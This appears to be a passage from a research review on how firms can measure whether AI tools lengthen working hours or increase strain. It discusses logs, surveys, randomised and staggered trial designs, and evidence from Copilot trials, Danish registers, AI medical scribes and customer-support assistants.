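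To check the logs, a dozen volunteers should keep a diary of their working hours for two weeks before the tool arrives and two weeks after. Suppose they record eight hours a day both times, but their average logged span rises from 6.5 hours to 7.5. The extra hour comes from how the logs measure time, and the firm should not report it as a longer day. If they instead record nine hours a day after the tool arrives, people are probably working longer. The firm should keep the same list of work applications throughout, except for adding the AI tool, and report the tool's active time separately.

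### Inferring burnout from logs

Some researchers want to use logs to detect exhaustion as well as hours. *BurnRiSc* (Sanko, Tian and Guizani, 2026) studies open-source programmers, whose activity on GitHub is public. It replaces the questions in the Oldenburg Burnout Inventory, which measures exhaustion and disengagement, with 14 signals. Work at unusual hours and tired-sounding language count towards exhaustion, while fewer commits and abandoned pull requests count towards disengagement. The software compares each signal with its past level for the same person and combines the results into a monthly risk score.

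The test covered 68 people, ten of whom had publicly said they were burned out. For six of the ten, the score rose above a threshold 6 to 15 months before the announcement and stayed above it for at least three months. But 11 of the 46 people in the comparison group also crossed the threshold. Some of them may have been burned out without saying so.

Sanko and colleagues used the ten known cases to decide how much weight to give each signal, which makes the results look better than they would on new people. When they left out one case at a time, seven of the ten still scored higher than 80% of the comparison group. In a firm of 200 people with ten heading for burnout, that cut-off would flag seven of the ten and 38 of the other 190, so only about one flag in six would be right.

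AI makes the score harder to interpret. Activity at unusual hours has the largest weight, so an agent left running overnight under someone's name could make a rested person look exhausted. Sanko and colleagues point out the opposite error, where an agent keeps up the number of commits while its user loses interest. People may also use AI to write the messages that the software checks for signs of fatigue. The method needs years of history for each person, so it can't assess recent hires. Nobody has yet compared its scores with the same people's answers to the questionnaire.

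ActivTrak bases its "burnout risk" measure on hours, as the share of employees who spend more than 75% of the year well above their employer's target for productive time. It fell by 22% over the three years, to 5%. The fall may mean that fewer people work very long days, but someone can be exhausted while meeting the target exactly, and an employer can reduce its measured burnout risk by raising the target.

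### Limits on monitoring employees

Legal limits on monitoring staff vary by country. In the European Union and Britain, data protection law requires a firm to have a lawful reason for monitoring, tell staff about it and collect no more data than it needs. Consent is rarely enough, since employees may not feel free to refuse. German works councils, which represent a firm's employees, have a say over any technology that can monitor staff. American federal law gives employers much more freedom to monitor their own systems, although New York State requires written notice.

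Inferring burnout carries extra legal risk because European law gives special protection to health data. The EU's AI Act also bans most workplace systems that infer emotions from biometric data, which can include the way someone types. The ban doesn't cover analysis of what someone writes, so a tool like BurnRiSc may fall outside it but still break data protection rules.

Employees also want employers to declare their use of tracking software, which employees see becoming more common, according to *Now is the time for employers to be open* (Hale, 2026). Sanko and colleagues want a high score to prompt people to think about how they feel, never to trigger an evaluation by someone else. They warn that people will hide the signals if the score affects their standing.

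Monitoring can also raise the pace a firm is trying to measure. The incentive model predicts this where rewards depend on measured output. Staff who know the firm tracks their active time may skip breaks, or keep moving the mouse to appear active. A meta-analysis of 94 worker samples by Ravid and colleagues (2022) found that electronic monitoring increased stress, and found no evidence that it improved performance.

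A firm that starts logging on the day it introduces AI can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of being monitored. It should start about three months earlier, so that people have time to get used to the monitoring, and log teams still waiting for the tool in the same way. It needs to record only the time and type of each event, not the content of messages and prompts. As with the survey answers, an outside body can hold the individual records, give managers averages for teams of ten or more, and delete the records once the comparison is finished.

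## Establishing whether AI caused the change

A firm can see roughly what would have happened without an AI tool by looking at teams still waiting for it. Without that comparison, even accurate logs and surveys can mislead. Busy people may be the most likely to adopt AI, which was one problem with ActivTrak's comparison of users and non-users. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company where early adopters were far more productive than their colleagues even before they adopted AI, with a monthly count of pull requests nearly two standard deviations higher.

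Comparing people with themselves over time removes lasting differences between people, but each person's workload still varies from week to week. Suppose an analyst works 40 hours in a quiet week and uses AI for two of them. In the last week of the quarter, she works 50 hours and uses AI for six. Her heavy-use week is ten hours longer, but the quarter-end deadline explains both the longer hours and the extra AI use.

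A study of 16,223 engineers at Microsoft used this approach, comparing each engineer's weeks with one another over a 43-week period. He and colleagues count it among the studies closest to their own. It adjusted for the time engineers spent coding and using a web browser. For the same coding time, engineers completed about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, most heavily than in weeks when they didn't use it.

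Adjusting for coding time accounts for long weeks better than for intense ones. An engineer who codes for 25 hours under pressure may finish more than she would in 25 relaxed hours, and may also ask Copilot for more help. The result held up when the researchers checked for smaller pull requests and easier tasks, but coding time does not measure effort. The method is also a poor fit for a firm that wants to know whether AI leads engineers to code for longer, because adjusting for coding time hides that change.

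### Three designs

Researchers have better ways to find out what a tool did, but each depends on an assumption that can fail.

| Design | What it compares | What has to be true | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised access | People or teams who win a draw for the tool, and those who lose | One group's tool doesn't affect the other group | The losers use AI anyway, or take on work from the winners |
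| Staggered rollout | The change in teams that have the tool, and in teams still waiting | Both would have changed equally without it | The firm gives the tool first to teams whose workload is already growing |
| Exposure by occupation | Jobs that AI could help with a lot, and jobs it could help with little | Hours in both would have moved in parallel without AI | Exposed jobs differ in other ways, and many people in them don't use AI |

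If access is randomised, busy people are as likely as anyone else to get the tool. The firm should compare everyone who was offered the tool with everyone who wasn't, including those who were offered it but never used it. Dropping these non-users would mean comparing people who chose to use the tool with everyone else. Even large trials can be imprecise. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined trials at three companies, with 4,867 developers in all, and found that an AI coding assistant raised completed tasks by 26%, with a margin of error from about 6% to 46%.

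In a staggered rollout, the firm estimates the AI's effect with a calculation called difference-in-differences. Suppose mental demand, on a scale from 0 to 100, rises from 50 to 60 in teams that get an AI agent in January. In teams waiting until July, it rises from 48 to 54 over the same months because the firm has won a big customer. Subtracting the waiting teams' 6 points from the other teams' 10 leaves an effect of 4 points. The teams can start at different levels, but their scores must have been changing at the same rate before January. The firm can check this by doing the same calculation for those earlier months, when the answer should be close to zero.

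Teams that already have the tool make a poor comparison for teams that get it later. Suppose the tool raises mental demand by 2 points for every month a team uses it, and some teams get it in January and the rest in July. After July, demand rises by 2 points a month in both groups, so comparing their changes would show no effect. The firm should compare each team only with teams that don't have the tool yet.

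People who appear not to use AI may be using it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the logs of two coding tools showed no use by 113 developers, but 36 of them had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-made. When the researchers counted such pull requests as AI use, the estimated effect of AI grew.

When nobody has recorded who uses AI, researchers can use each occupation's exposure to it instead. They score occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with, and check whether hours changed more in high-scoring occupations. But *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that exposure scores explain only some of the variation in who uses AI, and that in most occupations, fewer than half of workers use it.

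### Randomising teams

Randomly assigning AI to individuals gives the wrong answer if the people who get it create work for those who don't. He et al. found that the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled as AI use spread. Suppose half the programmers in a team get an agent and everyone reviews everyone's code. Workload rises by 10% for those with the agent and by 6% for their colleagues, who have more code to review. A comparison within the team shows a difference of only 4 percentage points, although everyone is busier. The comparison can also overstate the increase, for example if colleagues without the agent get quicker answers from those who have it.

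Firms should assign the AI tool to whole teams at random, so that they can compare teams that have it with teams where nobody does. Teams that review each other's work should be assigned as one unit.

This makes the estimate less precise, because members of a team share a manager and deadlines and so tend to give similar answers. With m people in each team, and a correlation ρ between the answers of teammates, the number of people the firm needs goes up by a factor of:

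1 + (m − 1)ρ

With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 500 people in teams provide about as much information as 263 people drawn individually. This loss of information is usually worth accepting, because a larger sample can't correct for work that spills over from one group to the other.

### Exposure to AI and the longer workday

Jiang and colleagues used occupations' exposure to AI to argue that AI lengthens the workday. Their data come from the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for all 24 hours of the previous day. The main sample has 124,385 respondents aged 16 to 65, surveyed between 2004 and 2023. It excludes the technology industry because the study was about people who use AI, not those who build it. Respondents averaged 35.2 hours of work and 55.3 hours of leisure a week.

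Jiang and colleagues studied the November 2022 launch of ChatGPT by comparing diaries from 2022 and 2023. They ranked occupations by an existing score of how much ChatGPT could help with each one's tasks. Weekly work hours rose by 3.75 hours more, and leisure fell by 3.85 hours more, in an occupation three quarters of the way up the ranking than in one a quarter of the way up.

For the whole period from 2004 to 2023, Jiang and colleagues built their own score from patents. They used a language model to rate how closely the tasks of about 950 occupations matched some 9,000 heavily cited AI patents. A rise from the 25th to the 75th percentile of this score was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week. When they compared each occupation only with itself in other years, the increase was about half as large, at 1.15 hours. The leisure people lost was mainly time away from screens, such as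 time spent relaxing.

Jiang and colleagues then tested the incentive model's prediction about monitoring. They scored 65 occupations that people can do from home on how much AI could help an employer supervise each one. After the pandemic sent people home in 2020, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of this score was associated with 2.2 more hours of work a week among employees. Self-employed people showed no such change, as the model predicts. But the pandemic changed office work in many ways, and people whose jobs software can easily supervise may also have had a larger increase in video meetings or a larger drop in commuting.

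Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the effect depended on workers' bargaining power. They scored how far AI complements each occupation, meaning that it makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. An interquartile rise in this score added 0.75 fewer hours for workers with many employers competing for them than for other workers. When bargaining power was measured by vacancies relative to jobs, the difference was 2.9 hours. Since the rise added about 2 hours for other workers on that measure, workers in the tightest labour markets appear to have worked slightly less as AI advanced, which fits the model's income effect.

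Two measures of competition between firms for customers gave weaker results. Hours increased less where firms had more power to set prices, and so more profit to share with staff. The difference was 0.6 hours on one measure and 1.55 hours on the other, and only the larger difference was statistically significant.

Jiang and colleagues also considered whether the remaining staff worked longer hours because they were doing the work of people who had lost their jobs. They found little relationship between AI exposure and employment, which makes this explanation unlikely.

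### How strong the evidence for longer hours is

The result for 2004 to 2023 rests on patents that cover more than AI assistants. The influential patents that Jiang and colleagues highlight include Microsoft's auto-completion from 2002, Apple's multi-touch gestures from 2013 and a doorbell communication system from 2015. The score therefore partly measures how much an occupation had to do with digital technology in general. Hours in such jobs may have grown because of laptops and smartphones, long before workers had AI assistants.

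The ChatGPT result doesn't depend on patents, but it comes from only 8,148 people who each described a single day. With its margin of error, the estimate of 3.75 hours ranges from about 0.9 to 6.6. When Jiang and colleagues split the sample by how well generative AI complements each occupation, the same rise in exposure was associated with about 8.9 more hours in one group and 4.5 in the other. Both figures are higher than the whole-sample estimate, which suggests the method is sensitive to how researchers divide the data.

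The paper's main text also doesn't show whether hours in exposed occupations were already diverging from those in other occupations before ChatGPT. A simple check would be to compare 2021 with 2022, as if ChatGPT had come out a year earlier. If exposed occupations gained hours then too, AI assistants could not be the reason.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. A survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 24% of American workers used generative AI at work in August 2024, after these diaries end. Suppose 40% of people in the more exposed occupation used it in 2023, and 10% in the less exposed one. If AI affected only its users, that 30-percentage-point difference would have to produce the whole 3.75-hour effect, so each user would have to work 12.5 hours a week longer. The effect per user could be smaller if non-users also worked longer to keep up with colleagues, but that would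 have had to happen within a year of ChatGPT's launch.

The diaries are still useful because they include unpaid work at home, which employers' records often miss. They are a reason to look for longer hours in exposed jobs, but they are weak evidence that generative AI caused the longer hours. They also end in 2023, so they provide no evidence about AI agents.

### The Copilot trial

Random assignment avoids most of these problems. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms, run between September 2023 and October 2024. Half the workers, chosen at random within each firm, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's programs for email, meetings and documents. The firms agreed to keep the groups separate for six months, and software recorded what people did in these programs.

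Having Copilot reduced the time people spent on email by 1.3 hours a week, from an average of 11.7 hours. They replied to about as many conversations as before. Time spent on email outside regular working hours fell by 0.3 hours a week, from 2.2 hours, which is direct evidence that an AI assistant does not necessarily push work into the evening.

For people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks, Dillon and colleagues estimate a larger saving of 3.6 hours. They divide the average saving by about 0.36, the amount by which winning a licence raised the share of regular users. This attributes the entire saving to regular users, so 3.6 hours is too high if occasional users also saved time. In a newer version of the paper, they count everyone who used the tool, about 80% of those offered it, and report two fewer hours of email a week in the second half of the trial. They also find that these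 people worked less outside regular hours.

Time in meetings didn't change on average. A companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), reports that meeting time fell significantly in as many firms as it rose significantly. The number of documents people completed didn't change significantly either, and the newer version reports no detectable shift in how much work people did or in their mix of tasks. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle email on their own, but need to agree with colleagues to shorten meetings or take on new responsibilities. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot.

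The trial doesn't show that anyone worked shorter days, and it didn't measure strain. The software recorded email, meetings and documents, so time saved on email may have gone to work it didn't record, such as spreadsheets or phone calls. The email figure also includes short gaps between messages, so if Copilot's summaries lead people to open messages in fewer batches, recorded email time can fall by more than actual email time. Microsoft, which sells Copilot, ran the study, though random assignment left it little room to bias the results in Copilot's favor by choosing who was in each group.

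### The Danish registers

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) can track total hours because it links a survey of workers to official monthly records of their pay and hours up to December 2024. The survey, conducted in late 2024, covered about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could help with, including accountants, teachers and software developers. The paper uses difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with non-users in the same occupations before and after the launch of ChatGPT.

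Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use the tools earned about 9% more than comparable non-users. All of this gap existed before ChatGPT launched, so a simple comparison would wrongly credit AI with it. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours after the launch, and ruled out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. For hours, that is 48 minutes in a 40-hour week. Earnings didn't change even among daily users or people who reported new tasks. An earlier version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), reached the same conclusion and ruled out effects larger than 1%.

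The earlier version also put the average time saving at 3%. If users had cut their recorded hours by that much, the study should have detected it. Instead, 85% of users said in the survey that they spent saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure.

Among users whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 12% reported extra work because of AI, including 8% who had taken on entirely new tasks. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% had taken on new tasks. More than a third of the new tasks involved checking AI output or making sure its use followed ethical and legal rules. Even among people who had never used a chatbot, 4% reported extra work because of AI. The share was 10% among teachers, who mostly had to deal with their students' use of it.

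The Danish evidence of new tasks may not conflict with the Copilot trial, in which people's tasks didn't change. The trial counted emails, meetings and documents, so it would largely miss a change such as a teacher starting to check essays for AI-written passages. The Danish evidence on new tasks relies on what people said about the effects of AI, and is weaker than the evidence on hours.

Recorded hours may miss unpaid overtime, and they can't show whether people worked harder in the same hours. Comparing users with non-users also wouldn't reveal an effect that AI had on everyone. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for such an effect by looking at the 11 occupations' combined share of all hours worked in Denmark, which held steady at 20%. If AI had lengthened the week in these occupations by 10%, roughly the effect Jiang and colleagues found, and employment hadn't changed, that share would have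 risen to nearly 22%.

The trial and the registers together suggest that the chat assistants of 2023 and 2024 are unlikely to have caused a large increase in hours. Neither rules out a modest rise in unpaid hours or work intensity. Both ended before most programmers began using AI agents.

### Measuring strain in a trial

In a trial from October 2026 that measured mental load directly, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues asked 297 people to write two professional briefs with an AI assistant (*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*). For the first brief, a randomly chosen group had to state their goals and break the task into steps before the assistant wrote a draft. This group wrote better briefs than the others, but found the work more mentally demanding and the assistant less helpful.

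Both groups used AI, so the trial can't show whether AI itself adds to mental load. It does show that a tool's design can change the load, and that more load isn't always a bad sign. The group given the extra steps also wrote a better second brief, even though they wrote it without those steps. A firm that measures strain should therefore also measure the quality of the work. The session was too short to show whether people would tire of the extra steps over a working week. Clinics have also run trials of AI tools that write up doctors' notes.

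### A design for a firm of 500

Suppose a firm with 50 teams of ten wants to introduce AI agents. By late 2026 most of its staff will already use chat assistants, so the firm can find out what agents add, but it can't compare AI with no AI.

The firm should sort its teams into 25 pairs with similar work and similar survey answers, then toss a coin to decide which team in each pair gets agents first. The other team waits six months. Managers shouldn't choose the order, because they are likely to put their busiest or keenest teams first. Logging and surveys can keep to the schedules given earlier, with the last comparison at six months. Once the waiting teams have agents too, later surveys can still show whether strain keeps rising, but they can no longer show whether agents are the cause.

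Managers need to agree in advance how they will set targets during the trial. If they raise targets only for teams with agents, the trial will measure the combined effect of agents and higher targets. A firm that plans to raise targets everywhere may want to know this combined effect, but it should say so before the trial and record every change to targets. Waiting teams shouldn't put off difficult projects until their agents arrive, because this would make their work during the six-month wait unusually easy.

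The firm should also choose two main outcomes beforehand, such as weekly hours and the mental demand of the last full working day, because if it tests 20 outcomes, chance alone will probably make at least one look significant. It should analyse each team in the group the coin toss assigned it to, even if some members never use their agents or people in a waiting team find a way to get one.

The table shows the smallest effect the firm would have an 80% chance of detecting. It assumes that seven people in each team answer both before and after, that each person's two answers correlate at 0.6, and that changes among teammates correlate at 0.1.

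| Outcome | Standard deviation between people | Smallest effect the firm is likely to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand, from 0 to 100 | 20 points | 7 points |
| Weekly hours | 8 hours | 2.7 hours |

This firm would probably detect an effect on hours as large as the one in the American diaries, but it would miss any effect small enough to be consistent with the Danish results. Asking about hours in four consecutive weeks and averaging the answers would help, because much of the week-to-week variation is random.

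When the estimated effect is close to zero, the firm should report the margin of error instead of concluding that agents had no effect. For example, if teams with agents work half an hour a week longer, with a margin of error of 1.9 hours either way, agents may have shortened the week by up to 1.4 hours or lengthened it by up to 2.4.

If everyone already has agents, the firm can randomly assign training and encouragement instead. In the Danish survey, 76% of workers had used chatbots where employers encouraged it, compared with 41% where employers did nothing. If encouragement raised the use of agents by the same 35 percentage points, the firm would have to divide any difference between the two groups by 0.35 to estimate how agents affect the people who start using them because of the encouragement. The same division would widen the margin of error, so the firm could reliably detect only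 changes in mental demand of about 20 points or more. It would learn more by waiting for its next new tool and giving it to half the teams first.

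## Clinics and customer support, where time and volume are both recorded

Hospitals and customer support centres already keep most of the records required for such a trial. A clinic's electronic health record logs how long a doctor spends writing notes, how much of that she does in the evening and how many patients she sees. Support software logs how long each chat lasts, how many chats a worker has open at once and how many problems he solves. Visits and chats also vary less in size than pull requests, so a rise in their number is more likely to mean more work. Researchers can therefore measure the two inputs to the rebound formula for the same people: the time a tool saves on each case and the number of cases they add.

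### Trials of AI scribes

An AI scribe records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. Hospitals have adopted these tools quickly. In one health system described in *Beyond human ears*, more than 7,000 doctors used them in over 2.5 million visits within 14 months.

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), to one of two scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to a control group. The two-month trial began in November 2024. Doctors with Nabla cut their time per note by 9.5% compared with the control group, with a margin of error from about 2% to 17%. Doctors with DAX Copilot showed no clear change.

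Even the Nabla saving was small. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, Nabla users spent 41 seconds less on each note than before the trial, but the control group also got 18 seconds faster. The 23-second difference adds up to less than eight minutes over 20 patients. Doctors used Nabla in only about 30% of visits, so if the whole saving came from those visits, it was nearly 80 seconds each time.

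The doctors' ratings of strain improved more consistently than their speed. On a task-load scale from 0 to 400, scores fell by 40 points with DAX and 32 with Nabla, relative to the control group, though the Nabla result is just short of statistical significance. DAX users reported less strain even though the logs recorded almost no time saved. Perhaps a visit is less tiring when the doctor can listen without typing. But the doctors knew whether they had a scribe, and people who like a new tool may rate their work in general more favorably. Lukac and colleagues say that larger trials need to confirm these results.

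Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, present a 24-week trial at the University of Wisconsin. All 66 clinicians got an AI scribe and were randomly assigned to start in week 1, 7 or 13. Half of them used it for at least 71% of their notes. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) reports that the scribe saved 21 minutes of note-writing per eight-hour workday and that burnout fell by 20%. The share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%, and the improvement did not fade during the trial.

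The Wisconsin clinicians had to be willing to use the tool, so they may have gained more than reluctant colleagues would. Afshar and Baumann's team interviewed ten of them afterwards, and nearly all said they would be disappointed, or would think about leaving, if the hospital took the scribe away. A third randomised trial, in which doctors tried two scribes in turn, also found less burnout and less time spent writing notes, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*.

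Studies without a control group tend to report larger benefits. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, but the study had no comparison group. In a group of 3,442 doctors described in *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes for scribe users, but it also fell from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes for non-users. More than half of the users' improvement might therefore have happened without the scribe.

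*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pools results from many studies and draws cautious conclusions about burnout. Results differ so much between hospitals that another hospital trying an AI scribe could plausibly see no improvement.

### Evening work

Doctors often finish their notes at home, and the evidence on whether AI scribes reduce this after-hours work is mixed. In the Wisconsin trial, work outside scheduled hours fell by an average of 30 minutes. However, converting each person's records to an eight-hour day produced some extreme values. When the researchers dropped the top 3% of observations, the reduction shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. The reduction in note-writing time held up under a similar check.

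In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, scribe users' time in the health record fell by 2.0 minutes per appointment, compared with 0.4 minutes for other clinicians, but evening documentation did not differ between the groups. A study of 99 clinicians cited in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) found that documentation took about 46 seconds less per patient with DAX, but after-hours time in the record rose. Some doctors may have put off checking the drafts until the evening.

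Evening work fell at a Massachusetts health system where a human scribe reviewed and finished the AI's drafts. I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025) reports that primary care clinicians there also became more productive financially within 50 days. These results show what doctors gain when someone else checks the drafts, so the firm still has to count the scribe's hours.

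Doctors' own estimates of the time saved are a poor substitute for logs. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* also describes a study of 252 doctors in which 86.5% believed that they spent less time on documentation, but those doctors were no more likely than the others to have saved time according to the records. Doctors' answers may still be useful for measuring strain. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 70% of 141 scribe users said that the tool had reduced their mental workload during consultations, and only 2% said it had increased it. These figures cover current users, so they would leave out doctors who had tried a scribe and given up.

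### How much saved time went to extra patients

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) is the largest study with figures for both time and visits. It covers 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, 1,809 of whom received a scribe between June 2023 and August 2025. It uses difference-in-differences to compare these adopters with colleagues who had no scribe. Adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, and saw 0.49 more patients a week than they otherwise would have.

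Before they had the scribe, adopters saw an average of 28.2 patients a week, so 0.49 more is an increase of 1.7%. The 16 minutes saved are 3.3% of eight hours. If an extra patient takes up as much of the schedule as an average one, the rebound is:

(0.49 ÷ 28.2) ÷ (16 ÷ 480) = 52%

About half of the saved time therefore went to extra patients. Clinicians' weekly hours don't affect this estimate because both figures are shares of the same scheduled time. The margin of error on the number of visits alone means this rebound could be anywhere between 18% and 86%.

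The assumed length of a visit could be too long or too short. Scheduled time includes gaps, and an extra patient who fills a cancelled appointment takes up none of the time saved on notes. The clinician then loses one of these gaps, which Green calls porosity, so her day becomes more intense even though the schedule looks the same. But each visit also creates work outside the schedule. Adopters originally spent about 3.5 hours in the health record outside scheduled time for every eight hours within it. If all of that work grew in proportion to visits, the rebound would be about 75%.

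The same calculation gives very different results for different groups.

| Group | Documentation minutes saved per 8 scheduled hours | Extra patients per week | Rebound, with margin of error from visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adopters | 16.0 | 0.49 | 52% (18% to 86%) |
| Used the scribe in at least half of visits | 27.3 | 1.02 | 59% (28% to 91%) |
| Primary care | 26.9 | 0.18 | 9% (−23% to 41%) |
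| Medical specialties | 12.5 | 0.67 | 104% (45% to 163%) |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 27.6 | 1.94 | 110% (54% to 167%) |

Primary care clinicians saved twice as much time as medical specialists but added hardly any patients. They already saw 36 patients a week, compared with the specialists' 25, so they may have had few free slots to fill. The specialists appear to have used all the time they saved for more visits. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants added the most patients of any group in the table, yet their after-hours time in the record fell by about 20 minutes per eight scheduled hours.

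A simple before-and-after comparison would have missed the rebound, because adopters' visits fell from 28.2 to 26.8 a week. Visits to their colleagues without a scribe fell further, from 26.3 to 24.5. The estimate of half an extra patient depends on the two groups being comparable, but at four of the five health systems clinicians chose whether to have a scribe.

It is unclear from the data where the other half of the saved time went. Total time in the health record fell by 13.4 minutes, slightly less than documentation time did, so clinicians may have spent a few minutes more on other record work, such as answering patients' messages. After-hours time fell by 3.1 minutes for all adopters, too little to rule out chance. Rotenstein and colleagues did not measure burnout or track how clinicians used the time they saved, so it is unclear from the study whether work became more intense. One of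 the researchers, Rebecca Mishuris, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time savings are unlikely to fully explain the fall in burnout found by earlier studies.

Few other studies allow the same calculation. The Wisconsin trial measured twelve outcomes, but the number of patients seen was not one of them. A University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) study of 1,565 doctors found that scribe users had 0.80 more visits a week, an increase of 2.8%, but the university's summary does not report minutes saved. UCSF was also one of the five health systems in the larger study, so the two results are not independent.

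The UCSF study is more useful as a warning about billing data. Scribe users billed for 5.8% more work, measured in the units that American insurers use to price medical services, so billed work rose twice as fast as visits. Doctors may have done more in each visit, or the AI's fuller notes may have let them bill the same care at a higher rate. A hospital that measured output by billed work could therefore mistake the effect of fuller notes for more intense work or higher productivity.

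### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) is the best-known study of AI in customer support. It examines an assistant that a large software company introduced mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The assistant suggested replies to technical questions from small businesses, and workers could use, edit or ignore them. The data cover 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, of whom 1,636 received the assistant. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. Less experienced and less skilled workers resolved about 30% more, while the most skilled became only slightly faster and the quality of their chats fell a little.

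A worker can resolve more issues per hour by finishing each chat sooner, by keeping more chats open at once or by solving a larger share of problems:

issues per hour = chats open at once × (60 ÷ minutes per chat) × share resolved

NBER's *Measuring the Productivity Impact of Generative AI*, a summary of an earlier version that put the gain at 13.8%, reports that time per chat fell by about 9%. That alone would have raised output by about 10% (1 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 1.10), which is around three quarters of the gain. The remaining increase of about 3.5% (1.138 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.035) came from handling more chats at once and solving a larger share of problems. The split is approximate because Brynjolfsson and colleagues had chat times for all the workers but resolution figures for only some.

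Support workers can't use the time they save to leave early. Their software assigns chats to whoever is available, so finishing one sooner brings the next one sooner. During a busy shift, nearly all the saved time goes to more chats, a rebound close to 100%. Whether the work also becomes more intense depends on how demanding each minute is. Handling more chats at once probably takes more effort, but a chat that is shorter because the assistant supplied the answer may take less.

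These workers had a reason to speed up, since managers estimated that bonuses, mostly for chats per hour and the share resolved, made up 20% to 40% of take-home pay. Some of the 15% could therefore be extra effort, as the incentive model predicts. But during outages of the assistant, workers who had used it still performed better than they had before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely, which suggests that they had learned from it.

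The job also seems to have become more pleasant. Customers wrote more politely and were less likely to ask for a supervisor, which matters in work that exposes people to a lot of anger. Fewer workers quit, mainly because more of the newer ones stayed. Lower turnover reflects strain only indirectly, but it is some evidence that the faster pace was not driving people out. A firm that repeats this comparison should match workers by length of service, since some may quit in their first month, before they receive the tool.

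### A newer experiment at Alibaba

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found a smaller effect in a study of similar size. For four weeks in early 2024, the Chinese online retailer Alibaba gave an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half of 5,940 customer service workers, all with less than a year's experience. The assistant suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. Workers with access identified problems 7.9% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter overall, a saving of about five seconds out of nearly eight minutes. Because workers usually had two or three chats open at once, this would free only about three minutes of a worker's time per 100 chats.

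Customers rated the service slightly higher, though just as many came back within three days with the same problem. Workers sent a larger share of the messages, and the time they spent typing did not change detectably. The experiment did not test whether workers felt more or less strained. Its main outcomes are measured per chat, so they don't show how many more chats workers handled in a shift.

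The assistant seems to have encouraged multitasking among the fifth of workers with the highest earlier ratings. Ni and colleagues estimate that using it in every chat rather than none would raise the time these workers spent away in other customers' chats by 27%. They used it in only 18% of chats, so the actual increase was about 5%, and the evidence for it is statistically weak. Half of the times they left a chat, they went to a customer whose problem they had not yet diagnosed. The customers they left waited longer for replies and were more likely to contact Alibaba again within ten minutes.

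These top workers' ratings also fell, while those of the lowest-rated fifth rose by an estimated 0.81 points out of five. Both changes may be partly due to chance, since people with extreme ratings one month tend to be closer to average the next. The lowest-rated workers' ratings rose by 0.80 points before any comparison with the control group. Comparing them with equally low-rated colleagues would normally have removed part of that rise, so the true effect is probably smaller than 0.81 points.

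### Harder remaining calls

Many firms now put a chatbot in front of their support staff, so that people handle only what the chatbot can't. Suppose a worker used to take 60 easy contacts a day at 4 minutes each and 20 hard ones at 12 minutes each, so that each kind filled four hours. If a chatbot takes over the easy ones, she can handle 40 hard contacts in the same eight hours. She works just as fast as before, and her day no longer has any easy stretches. But her manager may think she has slowed down, because her contacts per day have halved and her average time per contact has doubled from 6 minutes to 12.

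Neither support study can show how common this is. All of Alibaba's customers went through a chatbot first, whether or not their worker had the assistant, so the experiment could not isolate the chatbot's effect. The assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied helped workers with their chats but did not take over any of them. To detect the problem, a firm should sort contacts by type before introducing a chatbot, compare handling times only within each type, and ask staff how mentally demanding their whole shift was.

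### Who sets the volume

The difference in rebound between the two settings probably depends largely on who decides what happens after a case ends. Support workers get the next customer automatically. Clinicians have a schedule, and none of the five health systems in the study by Rotenstein and colleagues required scribe users to book more patients. Those clinicians appear to have kept about half of the saved time for something other than extra visits. Pay may also matter. Support workers earned bonuses for speed. Many American doctors earn more when they bill more, but they can bill more without seeing another patient.

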